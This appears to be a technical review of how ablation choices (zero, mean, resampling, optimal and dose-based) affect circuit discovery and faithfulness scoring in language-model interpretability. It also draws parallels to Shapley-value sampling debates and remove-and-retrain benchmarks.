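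Mondorf and colleagues ran the circuit search twice, replacing neurons' activations with their means in one run and with zeros in the other. With mean ablation, every unary circuit scored above 0.94 on its own operation, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model, and the binary circuits scored between 0.90 and 0.99. Zero ablation gave similar results for the binary operations but not for the unary ones. The circuits were about the same size under both ablations but contained noticeably different neurons, even where the zero-ablated circuit matched the model well.

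These differences are probably not due to chance. Mondorf and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds, and for each operation and each type of ablation (mean or zero), it converged on the same neurons. The binary circuits may agree better because they are larger. The circuit for putting the second string before the first kept 39% of the neurons, the most of any circuit, which left fewer neurons to ablate.

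One of Mondorf and colleagues' broader findings also depended on the ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuits for several unary operations could partly perform one another's operations. The circuit for repeating a string, for example, could also copy one with 90% accuracy. They report that the patterns they saw in the mean-ablated unary circuits did not appear under zero ablation. Under both ablations, though, unary circuits tended to share more neurons with one another than binary circuits did.

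Mean ablation may have added information when Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit for one operation on another. They set each neuron outside the circuit to its average over prompts for the circuit's own operation. Every copying prompt contains the word "copy", so these averages can preserve a signal to copy. When they ran the copying circuit on prompts that asked for the first and last characters to be swapped, it scored 0.64 over the whole output but only 0.01 on the characters that the two operations treat differently. They take this as a sign that the circuit keeps performing its original function, but the averages outside the circuit may also have signalled the original operation.

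The same issue affects their combined circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could repeat only the last character, but keeping the neurons of both gave 78% accuracy on that third operation. When the remaining neurons are set to their averages, the combined circuit's behaviour can depend on which operation the averages come from. Setting those neurons to zero removes this dependence. The result may still show that the model reuses components, but it may also come partly from the averages. A test with zeros, or with averages over all ten operations, would help separate the two effects.

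### Changes in the conclusion

Fewer cases affect what researchers conclude about the model. In GPT-2 XL, a peak around layer 16 seemed to show where the model recalls facts, but it nearly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens instead of adding noise. A more recent case concerns whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built prompts from random words. Each prompt has five words, then a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. Four sets of prompts each use words from a single frequency band, based on how common the words are in the training text, and a fifth set mixes the bands in natural proportions. Running ACDC on three samples of prompts from each set, in each of the five models, gave 75 circuits. The donor for each prompt had random words from the same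 band in place of the repeated five words.

Circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands, which looks like specialisation. To test whether this difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that ACDC had selected for all five sets. They then added the connections it had selected for only one set and measured how much accuracy rose on that set and on the others. If the added connections were specialised, accuracy should rise most on their own set.

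The advantage was small but statistically significant in all five models under resampling (p at most 0.028). It was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p at least 0.093), and it was close to zero under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the advantage was probably a product of resampling. The table shows the advantage in percentage points, calculated from their average gains.

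| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

These numbers support the conclusion less strongly than the significance tests do. In the three largest models, the estimated advantage is two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling, and it is also larger relative to its spread. The lack of significance therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about these estimates rather than a smaller effect.

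Mean ablation also cut the shared starting circuit's accuracy to at most 0.5% in those three models, so the gains under mean ablation measure something different from the gains under resampling. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare words in an exploratory test, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in every sample for every model, with p = 0.041 in two of the models.

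The zero-ablation results are hardly more informative. The three largest models fell below 0.4% accuracy, so an advantage could hardly have shown up. In Pythia-70M, adding the connections lowered accuracy. Only Pythia-160M gives a clear result, with a gain of 12.7 points both on the connections' own set and on the others.

In their second experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues had models choose between "is" and "are", with a nearer noun of the opposite number from the subject making the choice harder. Under resampling, only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage for circuits on their own band, of 1.9 points. The advantage fell to 0.2 points under zero ablation and to about zero under mean ablation, but the differences between ablations weren't significant after correcting for the number of models tested. They warn that an effect can be significant under one ablation and not under another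 without the two ablations disagreeing. Zero ablation had also reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, when guessing would give about 50%.

The same caution applies to the copying task. Resampling could plausibly create a small advantage there, because ACDC selected each band's connections while donors from that band filled in the rest of the network. ACDC may have kept some connections that mainly counteract those donors, and these would help most when the test uses the same kind of donor. No experiment shows that this happened, so added information is only a possible explanation.

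The main conclusion, that most of the connections' benefit is general, holds under both ablations. Under resampling, the connections selected for only one set improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on their own, and under mean ablation by 66–96% as much. The choice of ablation affects whether the connections seem slightly specialised or not specialised at all.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or giving a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models whose two rules relied on different components, the connections selected for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

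### Findings that held up

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is the broadest check on a published conclusion. It tests whether a task's circuit is specific to that task, using five language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science exam questions. If it is, ablating that circuit should reduce accuracy on the task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap is the difference between these two losses in accuracy.

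*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaces component outputs with zeros in its main experiments, then repeats the experiments using each component's average over corrupted prompts. The table gives the average specificity gap, in percentage points, for circuits made of whole components and circuits made of individual MLP neurons. The methods EAP-IG and RelP use gradients to estimate which parts matter.

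| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, circuits made of whole components are barely specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. The accuracy losses under the two ablations also correlate strongly, at 0.97 for components and 0.80–0.86 for neurons. Individual results depended more on the choice of ablation. For RelP's neuron circuits in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a matched random set, but changing the ablation shrank that difference from 48% to 39% of the original accuracy in one version and from 49% to 36% in the other.

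The gaps for neurons are somewhat larger with mean ablation than with zero ablation. This may be because zeroing any circuit does some general damage, which would obscure each circuit's effect on its own task. If so, zero ablation made the neuron circuits look slightly less specific than they are, but the contrast with whole components was large enough to show up anyway.

This check is limited because it changes only how the researchers test the circuits, not how they find them. Both replacements are also constants, so they could share a fault, such as switching on the same backup components. But the result for whole components also has support that doesn't depend on any replacement value. Under EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks share on average 56% of the components that appear in either one. If two circuits contain mostly the same components, ablating either one should have a similar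 effect.

Another finding is easier to trust because two quite different interventions support it. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the examples imply adding one to every sum. In Gemma-2 9B, they identified six attention heads that seem to carry the extra "+1" from the examples to the final question. They ablated the heads with a counterfactual donor, replacing their outputs with those from the same prompt with examples that used ordinary addition. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads had little effect.

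This result alone doesn't show that the heads carry the "+1". Their outputs on the ordinary prompt might signal the model to add nothing, and inserting that signal would also restore the ordinary sum. Removing a "+1" signal without inserting anything would have the same effect, because the model does ordinary addition by default.

Ye and colleagues therefore also added the heads' outputs to a prompt that involved no addition. Given "2=2, 3=?", the model normally answers 3. If the heads carry a "+1", adding their outputs should make 4 more likely. They tried this with every digit from 0 to 9 and included three more heads with weaker effects. Each head supplied only part of the change. For example, one raised the score of the next digit, and another lowered the score of the original digit. Together, the nine heads shifted the answer up by one.

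This experiment replaces nothing, so neither the loss of a normal activation nor a signal for ordinary addition can explain its result. The experiment could still work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, but the ablation makes that less likely because it shows that the six main heads matter when the model does the task by itself. Ye and colleagues also found the same kinds of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, although one group of heads gave weaker and less consistent signals in Mistral.

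## Can the ablation make a worse circuit score higher?

Researchers often use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Miller and colleagues had shown that these scores change with the choice of ablation, but that would be fairly harmless if every circuit's score changed in the same way. Geng and colleagues tested whether the ablation can also change the ranking, so that a circuit scores higher than another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

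A worse circuit can score higher because of context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs when everything outside it is replaced. Two circuits can respond differently to the same replacements, so one may score well because it works well with the replacement values rather than because it contains the parts that the model normally uses.

For example, suppose a model adds a signal, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, to a constant 3 from another component. One circuit keeps only the signal and another keeps only the constant. The table gives their average squared errors.

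| Replacement for the missing part | Circuit with the signal | Circuit with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |

Under zero ablation, the circuit that ignores the input scores much higher, because losing the constant lowers the score more than losing the signal does. Mean ablation and resampling both supply the constant from outside the circuit, so the circuit with the signal scores higher.

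### What counts as a misranking?

Geng and colleagues measured each circuit in two ways. The first is the score a researcher would normally use, here based on KL divergence over 100 validation prompts. For a circuit S and an ablation a,

F_a(S) = −(average KL divergence of S from the intact model under ablation a)

so a higher score means a closer match. The second measure, Q(S), is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. It uses 100 other prompts, each with three donors, and always resamples everything outside the circuit, whichever ablation F uses. Greater-Than is an exception, since there Q counts any later year as a success.

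If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the score misranks them when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B)

They tested this on 14 tasks. Four have published circuits in trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, the acronym task and the Python documentation task (Docstring). The other ten use small transformers from *InterpBench*, a benchmark of models that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained to implement circuits specified in advance.

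To test the score without a search algorithm, Geng and colleagues edited these circuits directly. They replaced anywhere from one connection to 75% of them with the same number from outside the circuit. For the acronym task, they swapped whole attention heads instead. They made thirty versions at each of six replacement levels, which gave 180 edited IOI circuits and 16,110 pairs to compare.

### Edited circuits

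The table shows how often the score misranked two edited circuits on the language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those cases.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
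| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Zero ablation was no better than chance on Greater-Than, since choosing at random would also misrank about half of the pairs. A minority of large losses raises the averages. Across the four tasks, the median loss was 1 point under resampling, 3 points under mean ablation and 14 points under zero ablation.

Many of these comparisons are easy because one circuit has far more swapped connections than the other. When both IOI circuits had 5% of their connections swapped, the misranking rate rose to 16% under resampling, 34% under zero ablation and 66% under mean ablation.

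Mean ablation also did badly when Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the published one. It misranked 33.9% of these pairs, while zero ablation misranked 3.9%. Most of mean ablation's failures involved light edits. Swapping 5% of the connections lowered agreement with the model from 99.0% to 94.7% on average, yet 25 of the 30 circuits edited this way scored higher than the original under mean ablation. No circuit with at least half of its connections swapped scored higher than the original.

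The result reverses under a different score, so it doesn't mean that zero ablation is the safer choice for IOI. The next table repeats the comparison with the published circuit using two other scores. Probability difference is the probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

| Score | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Logit difference | 2.2% | 5.0% | 78.9% |
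| Probability difference | 2.2% | 3.9% | 79.4% |

Overshoot may be one reason for the high rate in the mean column. A circuit overshoots when it separates the names more strongly than the model does, which worsens its KL divergence but improves its other two scores. Under mean ablation, two IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered 117% and 149% of the model's margin between the names, measured from a fully ablated model. If the published circuit overshoots here too, swapping out some of its connections could bring its probabilities closer to the model's even as it gets more answers wrong. Geng and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the zero column.

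The most extreme reversals occurred in the InterpBench models. In one of them, zero ablation scored the known circuit below all 30 circuits that had 75% of their connections swapped. Those edited circuits agreed with the model on 11% of answers on average, while the known circuit agreed on 99.9%. Mean ablation and resampling scored none of those 30 circuits above the known circuit.

The way Gupta and colleagues trained the models probably explains much of this. During training, they replaced the activation of a component outside the intended circuit with its activation from another input, and penalised the model if its answer changed. This makes the component less likely to carry information that the task needs, but the component can still contribute a constant. In the finished models, they found that components outside the circuits had an effect under zero ablation but not under mean ablation,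 as in the example with the constant 3.

### Circuits found by search

Nobody would propose a circuit with most of its connections swapped at random, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits from four search algorithms: ACDC, EAP-IG, its simpler predecessor EAP, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task with different prompts, and compared two circuits only if they were the same size and came from the same algorithm.

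The table pools the results for the four language-model tasks. The last row is calculated from their counts.

| | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs misranked | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Median loss in Q (points) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Average loss in Q (points) | 1.39 | 2.28 | 5.55 |
| Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Misranking is common here, but the resulting loss in Q is usually small. On all of these tasks except the acronym one, Q is based on 300 answers per circuit, so a loss of 0.67 points means two answers. Each prompt's three donors count as three answers, so a single prompt can shift Q by one point. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in Q for a pair to count, so in many of the misranked pairs it isn't clear that one circuit is better. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the larger losses under zero ablation.

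The results also differed between algorithms, which the pooled rates don't show. For EAP-IG, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation (46.2% compared with 37.6%), while for the other three algorithms zero ablation misranked the most pairs.

Any score will have more trouble ranking similar circuits than telling a circuit from random connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the easier test, comparing each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. A score can therefore show that a search found more than a random choice would, yet be unreliable for choosing between the results of two searches.

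### Is the standard fair?

Q always uses resampling, so this comparison favors resampling. A circuit that performs well with donor activations will tend to do well on both Q and the resampling score. If Q had used mean ablation, mean ablation would probably have had the fewest misrankings. The order of the pooled rates (18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2%) is therefore weak evidence that resampling is the best of the three.

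The choice of ablation can change which circuit agrees with the model more often. Zhang and colleagues compared the hand-built IOI circuit with circuits from another search method, Edge Pruning, on prompts that the model answers correctly. The hand-built circuit's agreement with the model was 1.2 points higher than theirs under mean ablation but 2.5 points lower under resampling. These circuits differ in size, so Geng and colleagues would not have paired them, but the same reversal could happen with circuits of equal size.

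Resampling can also contribute to a low Q. The published Docstring circuit has a Q of only 34%. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 77.1% under mean ablation to 47.2% under resampling. On this task, the "better" circuit in a pair may still fail to reproduce most of the model's answers.

Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that the known InterpBench circuits score between 97.3% and 100%. But Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models to ignore resampling outside the circuit, which enforced something close to a high Q. A better argument for Q is that it generally falls as more of a circuit's connections are swapped. For IOI, the published circuit scored 99.0%. After 75% of its connections were swapped, it scored 47.7%, about what guessing between the two names would give.

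The misrankings under resampling are also problematic as evidence of context distortion, because F and Q use the same kind of replacement in those cases. The circuit therefore runs in an equally distorted context both times. F and Q differ in their prompts and in what they compare, which is probabilities for F and answers for Q.

These measures can disagree without any ablation. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the intact model always gives its preferred one a probability of 0.9. Circuit B always gives that answer 0.6. Circuit W gives it 0.9 on 95% of prompts and 0.4 on the rest.

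| | Agreement with the model's answers | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit B | 100% | 0.23 |
| Circuit W | 95% | 0.03 |

This counts as a misranking, but W matches the model exactly on 95% of prompts, so it isn't obvious that it should score lower. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, but they think what matters is whether the disagreement leads researchers to choose circuits that behave substantially worse. Under resampling it seldom does, at least by the 5-point threshold.

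The comparison between ablations is stronger evidence that replacement values matter. The circuits and their Q values are the same under every ablation, so the change from donor activations to zeros must be what raises the misranking rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%. Q gives resampling an advantage, but this can't explain the whole difference, because mean ablation doesn't share that advantage and its rate was only 6.2%.

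### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues undid part of the ablation to test whether context distortion causes misrankings. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results, 50 under resampling and 25 each under mean and zero ablation. The two circuits in each pair had to differ by at least 0.5 points in Q, and the worse circuit had to score higher on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. The average difference in Q was 3.36 points.

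They then ran the intact model on each prompt and saved its signals. In a restoration, they put some of these signals back on connections outside the circuits, replacing the zeros, averages or donor activations. Both circuits and the rest of the ablation stay the same. This tests whether the circuit that originally had the higher Q now scores higher than the other.

For each pair, the search went as follows:

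1. Group the excluded connections by the component that receives them.
2. Pick 80% of the groups at random, restore their signals and check the order on the validation prompts. Do this ten times.
3. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, drawing each smaller set from the first successful larger one where possible.
4. Test every restoration that worked on the held-out prompts, without changing it.

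| Share of groups restored | Pairs corrected on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92 of 100 |
| 40% | 87 of 100 |
| 20% | 82 of 100 |
| 10% | 66 of 100 |
| 5% | 60 of 100 |
| Any level | 96 of 100 |

At the smallest level, the typical successful restoration affected one receiving component and 17 connections. Geng and colleagues conclude that context distortion contributed to these failures. They add that a circuit may depend on a few supporting signals that don't themselves carry out the task.

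The held-out prompts rule out one objection, that with up to 50 attempts per pair, some restoration was bound to fit the validation prompts by luck. Testing only the first successful restoration at each level would still have corrected 95 pairs.

But a restoration may carry over to new prompts without correcting anything in particular. The search looked only at pairs that the score had ordered wrongly, so any change that reversed the order counted as a repair. If the attempts were independent, 92 successes at the 80% level would also require only about 22% of restorations to reverse the order.

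Two controls would help show whether restoration favours the better circuit or just reshuffles the scores. The first is to run the same search on pairs that the score had ordered correctly and count how often restoration makes the order wrong. Geng and colleagues report no such test. The second is to compare the successful restorations with random ones of the same size. They state in an appendix that they did not run this control or test whether the location of the restored signals mattered.

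Zhang and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, show why a random control is useful. Restoring the heads they chose raised the IOI circuit's agreement with the model's errors about fivefold. When they instead restored random sets of heads with a matching structure, agreement ranged from 17.3% to 41.3%. The chosen heads raised agreement more than random ones did, but even a typical random set doubled the circuit's original agreement.

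Under resampling, restoration corrected 49 of those 50 pairs. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that donor activations can provide the wrong context, and a real activation can mislead when it is used with a different prompt. But the "better" circuit in these pairs was better under that same resampling, so the distorted context alone doesn't explain why the score disagreed with Q.

Restoration also can't distinguish spoofing from deletion. Putting back an intact signal removes the replacement's false information, but it also returns real information about the current prompt. The better circuit might have scored poorly because a donor misled it or because it lacked a connection the model needs, and restoring the signal would fix either problem. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit wouldn't compute by itself, and they present restoration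 as a diagnostic test, not as a new way to score circuits.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Even a perfect measure of behaviour wouldn't identify the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerates candidate explanations for small networks and finds several circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour with no error. All of them would get the highest possible Q, so Q couldn't show which one the network uses.

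Trained models can also reach the same behaviour in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. The models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI. The study tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in each model, copying their activations from a donor prompt to see which combinations reliably switch the answer. Switching it reliably took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

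Bayat Makou and colleagues' results for rare and common words suggest that two circuits with different connections may still do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports a functional test in which its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. A lower Q therefore shows that a circuit reproduces fewer of the model's answers under resampling, but it does not show that the circuit is further from the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a failure to rank behaviour.

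The InterpBench models come closest to a test of mechanism, because their circuits are known in advance. Across the ten models, zero ablation misranked 30% of the pairs comparing the known circuit with an edited one, with a median loss of about 7 points. Resampling misranked 3% and mean ablation 5%, both with median losses below half a point. Training with donor activations favours resampling here too, but mean ablation did nearly as well even though Gupta and colleagues did not train the models on averages.

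## What would a neutral removal require?

Researchers could rank circuits with more confidence if some replacement removed a component and did nothing else. Their objections to the existing methods suggest four conditions for such a neutral removal:

- Independence: the replacement carries no information about the current input.
- Naturalness: the whole resulting state, and not just the replaced part, is one that the model could reach on a real input.
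- Isolation: nothing else changes, so the weights and the retained activations stay as they were.
- No arbitrary choice: two researchers who ask the same question arrive at the same replacement.

A random donor's activation is independent and isolated, but it may not fit the activations around it. Using a complete run on another input makes the replacement natural as well as independent, but it is no longer isolated because every activation in the model changes.

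### Why independence and naturalness conflict

Let A be the component's activation, R the activations that the researcher retains alongside it, and A′ the replacement. R depends on the input, so an independent replacement must be independent of R:

P(A′ = a, R = r) = P(A′ = a) × P(R = r)

In the strict sense, naturalness means that the new pair takes each combination of values as often as the original pair does:

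P(A′ = a, R = r) = P(A = a, R = r)

Both equations can hold only if P(A = a, R = r) is the product of two separate probabilities, which means A and R were independent from the start. If the component is statistically related to anything the researcher keeps, no replacement meets both conditions.

Suppose that A and R are each +1 or −1 with equal chance and agree on 90% of inputs. With A′ from a random donor, they disagree half the time, so mismatches become five times as common as in the intact model. The researcher could instead draw A′ to fit R, giving it R's sign 90% of the time. Mismatches then return to their natural rate, but A′ equals the original A in

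0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of runs. The fitted draw carries as much information about R as A did, about 0.53 bits here. It removes only what A held and R did not. If A and R always agree, as in the earlier a-times-b example, the fitted draw restores A exactly and the ablation does nothing. Something close to this would probably happen with single neurons, since the rest of a layer usually determines a neuron's value almost completely.

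A weaker kind of naturalness requires only that each combination be possible. A constant can then meet both conditions if its value sometimes occurs with each retained state. In the 90% example, setting A to either +1 or −1 on every input qualifies, so the choice between them is arbitrary, and half of the runs still contain a combination that was rare in training.

### The same dispute over input features

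Researchers who explain predictions by their input features ran into this conflict too. A model can't run on a partial input, so to measure one feature's contribution, they have to fill in values for the features treated as unknown. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to the known ones, over every possible order of adding them. SHAP, a popular software package, applies this rule to models.

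Values for the missing features can come from the whole dataset (marginal sampling) or only from cases that match the known features (conditional sampling). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling. In their example, a function returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1. The table shows the case where both are 1.

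| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | ½ | ½ |
| Expected output, x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, x₂ known | ½ | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | ½ | ¼ |
| Credit to x₂ | 0 | ¼ |

Conditional sampling gives x₂ half the credit, although the function never uses it. Janzing and colleagues trace the mistake to confusing a feature of the world with the number entered into a program. Two features may be related in the world, but changing one input to the program doesn't change the other. Marginal sampling breaks only the link between the known and the missing features. The missing features are still drawn together from one case, much as several activations can come from one donor.

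Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional sampling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, someone could rewrite a function that returns x₁ so that it returns x₂. Its predictions on real data would stay the same, but marginal sampling would now give x₁ no credit. If x₁ is a person's sex, the rewrite hides a bias without removing it. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict high incomes from census data, then fine-tuned it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Marginal sampling gave sex zero credit in the new network, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks.

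They also show that marginal sampling can get a known answer wrong. In their artificial data, all 20 features of a normal case lie near 0 or all lie near 1, and in an outlier the first five lie near the opposite value from the rest. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. Marginal sampling failed on a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional sampling failed far less often. The cause resembles spoofing. The detector flags broken correlations, and marginal sampling breaks them by splicing two cases together, which creates new outliers.

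The two camps are answering different questions. The functions x₁ and x₂ behave identically on all real data, so you can't tell them apart by conditional sampling, but you can by marginal sampling. A researcher who wants to know which component a network uses needs to tell such cases apart, which is a reason to break the dependence. But a trained network's behaviour on spliced states is partly an accident of training, so the answer may describe something the network never does in normal use.

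Later work mostly looked for compromises. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches, since conditional methods need an additional model of how the features are related and marginal methods evaluate the model on inputs outside its training distribution. Both *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) look for a compromise that limits the influence of unrealistic inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the model's contribution from the contribution of dependence between features. In the example above, this would split x₂'s credit of ¼ into 0 from the function and ¼ from its correlation with x₁. Reporting both parts seems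 more useful than arguing over which is the true importance.

### Training a new model on the gaps

Retraining gives up isolation to keep the other conditions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), evaluates methods that rank pixels by importance. It replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply.

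On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the original network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, it scored 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered this way scored 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost. The retrained network may also use the surviving pixels in ways the original didn't, so these figures don't exactly separate the effect of lost information from the effect of misleading gaps.

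The drawback of retraining is that the result describes a different model. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But the drop shows only that those pixels held useful information that the others lacked. In the a-times-b example, a network retrained without a would learn to output 1 every time. This correctly shows that the task needs no information from a, but it shows nothing about the original network, which multiplied a by b.

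Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 small models, one for every combination of ten features, and found that the gains in accuracy from adding each feature matched the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed model. They present this as support for conditional sampling, and it is if the question is which features predict the outcome. But it also suggests that an accurate model's conditional values describe the data more than they describe the model.

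Retraining also involves arbitrary choices. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it can't make a map more informative about it. Yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a revised version of the test. The likely reason is that blurring changes the shape of the gaps. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network scored 71%, but when they removed one random block of the same area, it scored 28%. The network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered missing ones. So even with retraining, the measured importance depends on how much the retained parts reveal about the removed ones.

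### The best constant and the best-matched donor

Li and Janson's optimal ablation keeps independence and isolation but gives up naturalness. It settles the arbitrary choice of constant by using the one that does the least damage, because a more harmful total ablation doesn't remove any more information. That constant is unique only once the researcher has fixed the prompts and the measure of loss.

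Matched donors are somewhat less independent and fit the retained context better, but a full swap still inserts the opposite feature instead of removing the original one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement on a scale between the two prompts. Let a and a′ be a component's activations along one direction on a prompt and on its partner, and let m be their midpoint. The dose of a replacement value v is

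λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

so the original activation has a dose of +1, the partner's has −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, has 0. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement, 2 on the matching false one, and 5 on average over the whole dataset.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset average (5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
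| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation here pushes the signal on the true statement well past its value for a false one, and it doubles the correct signal on the false statement. The average damage over both prompts might look moderate, even though neither run resembles one without a signal.

Testing several doses also reveals more than testing one. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. They varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The contributions of 68 units changed significantly with the dose, and almost linearly. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median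 error of 9% of each unit's range.

Of those 68 units, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such units oppose the signal in the intact model too, so what looks like a backup taking over after an ablation may be this existing opposition weakening as its input weakens. A true backup switch should instead stay flat and then jump at some dose, so testing a series of doses can distinguish the two in a way that a single ablation can't.

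The midpoint isn't neutral in general. It requires a matched pair of prompts and leaves in place everything they share. If a component only takes the values +1 and −1, the midpoint is 0, which it never takes.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the compiled X-Proportion model, whose correct circuit differs between zero ablation and resampling. They argue that a set of prompts doesn't determine the best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation. On this view, no removal is neutral, because "without this component" is incomplete until someone specifies what replaces it.

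Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, give an example in which one node performs a task perfectly by itself. Two others always output +1 and −1, and the final output is the sum of all three. Zeroing the +1 node makes the output wrong, so the node looks essential. Resampling it changes nothing, since it has the same value on every input. Both results are correct, because the node is needed to rebuild the behaviour from scratch but doesn't help explain what varies with the input.

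A formal version of ablation leaves the choice open in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a complicated one. Its summary of an ablation experiment has three variables: the input X, a switch Z that records whether the ablation is on, and the output Y.

Y = M(X) if Z = 0

Y = D(X) if Z = 1

M is the intact model and D is the degraded behaviour the researcher expects after the ablation. The summary is exact if ablating the network produces D(X) and leaves all other behaviour unchanged. The researcher chooses both D and the replacement values, and the theory gives no reason to prefer zeros to averages or donor values.

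Having to state D in advance is still useful. On the IOI task, accuracy falls whether an ablation deletes the S-Inhibition Heads' position signal or reverses it, but only deletion would fit a D that specifies an even split between the two names.

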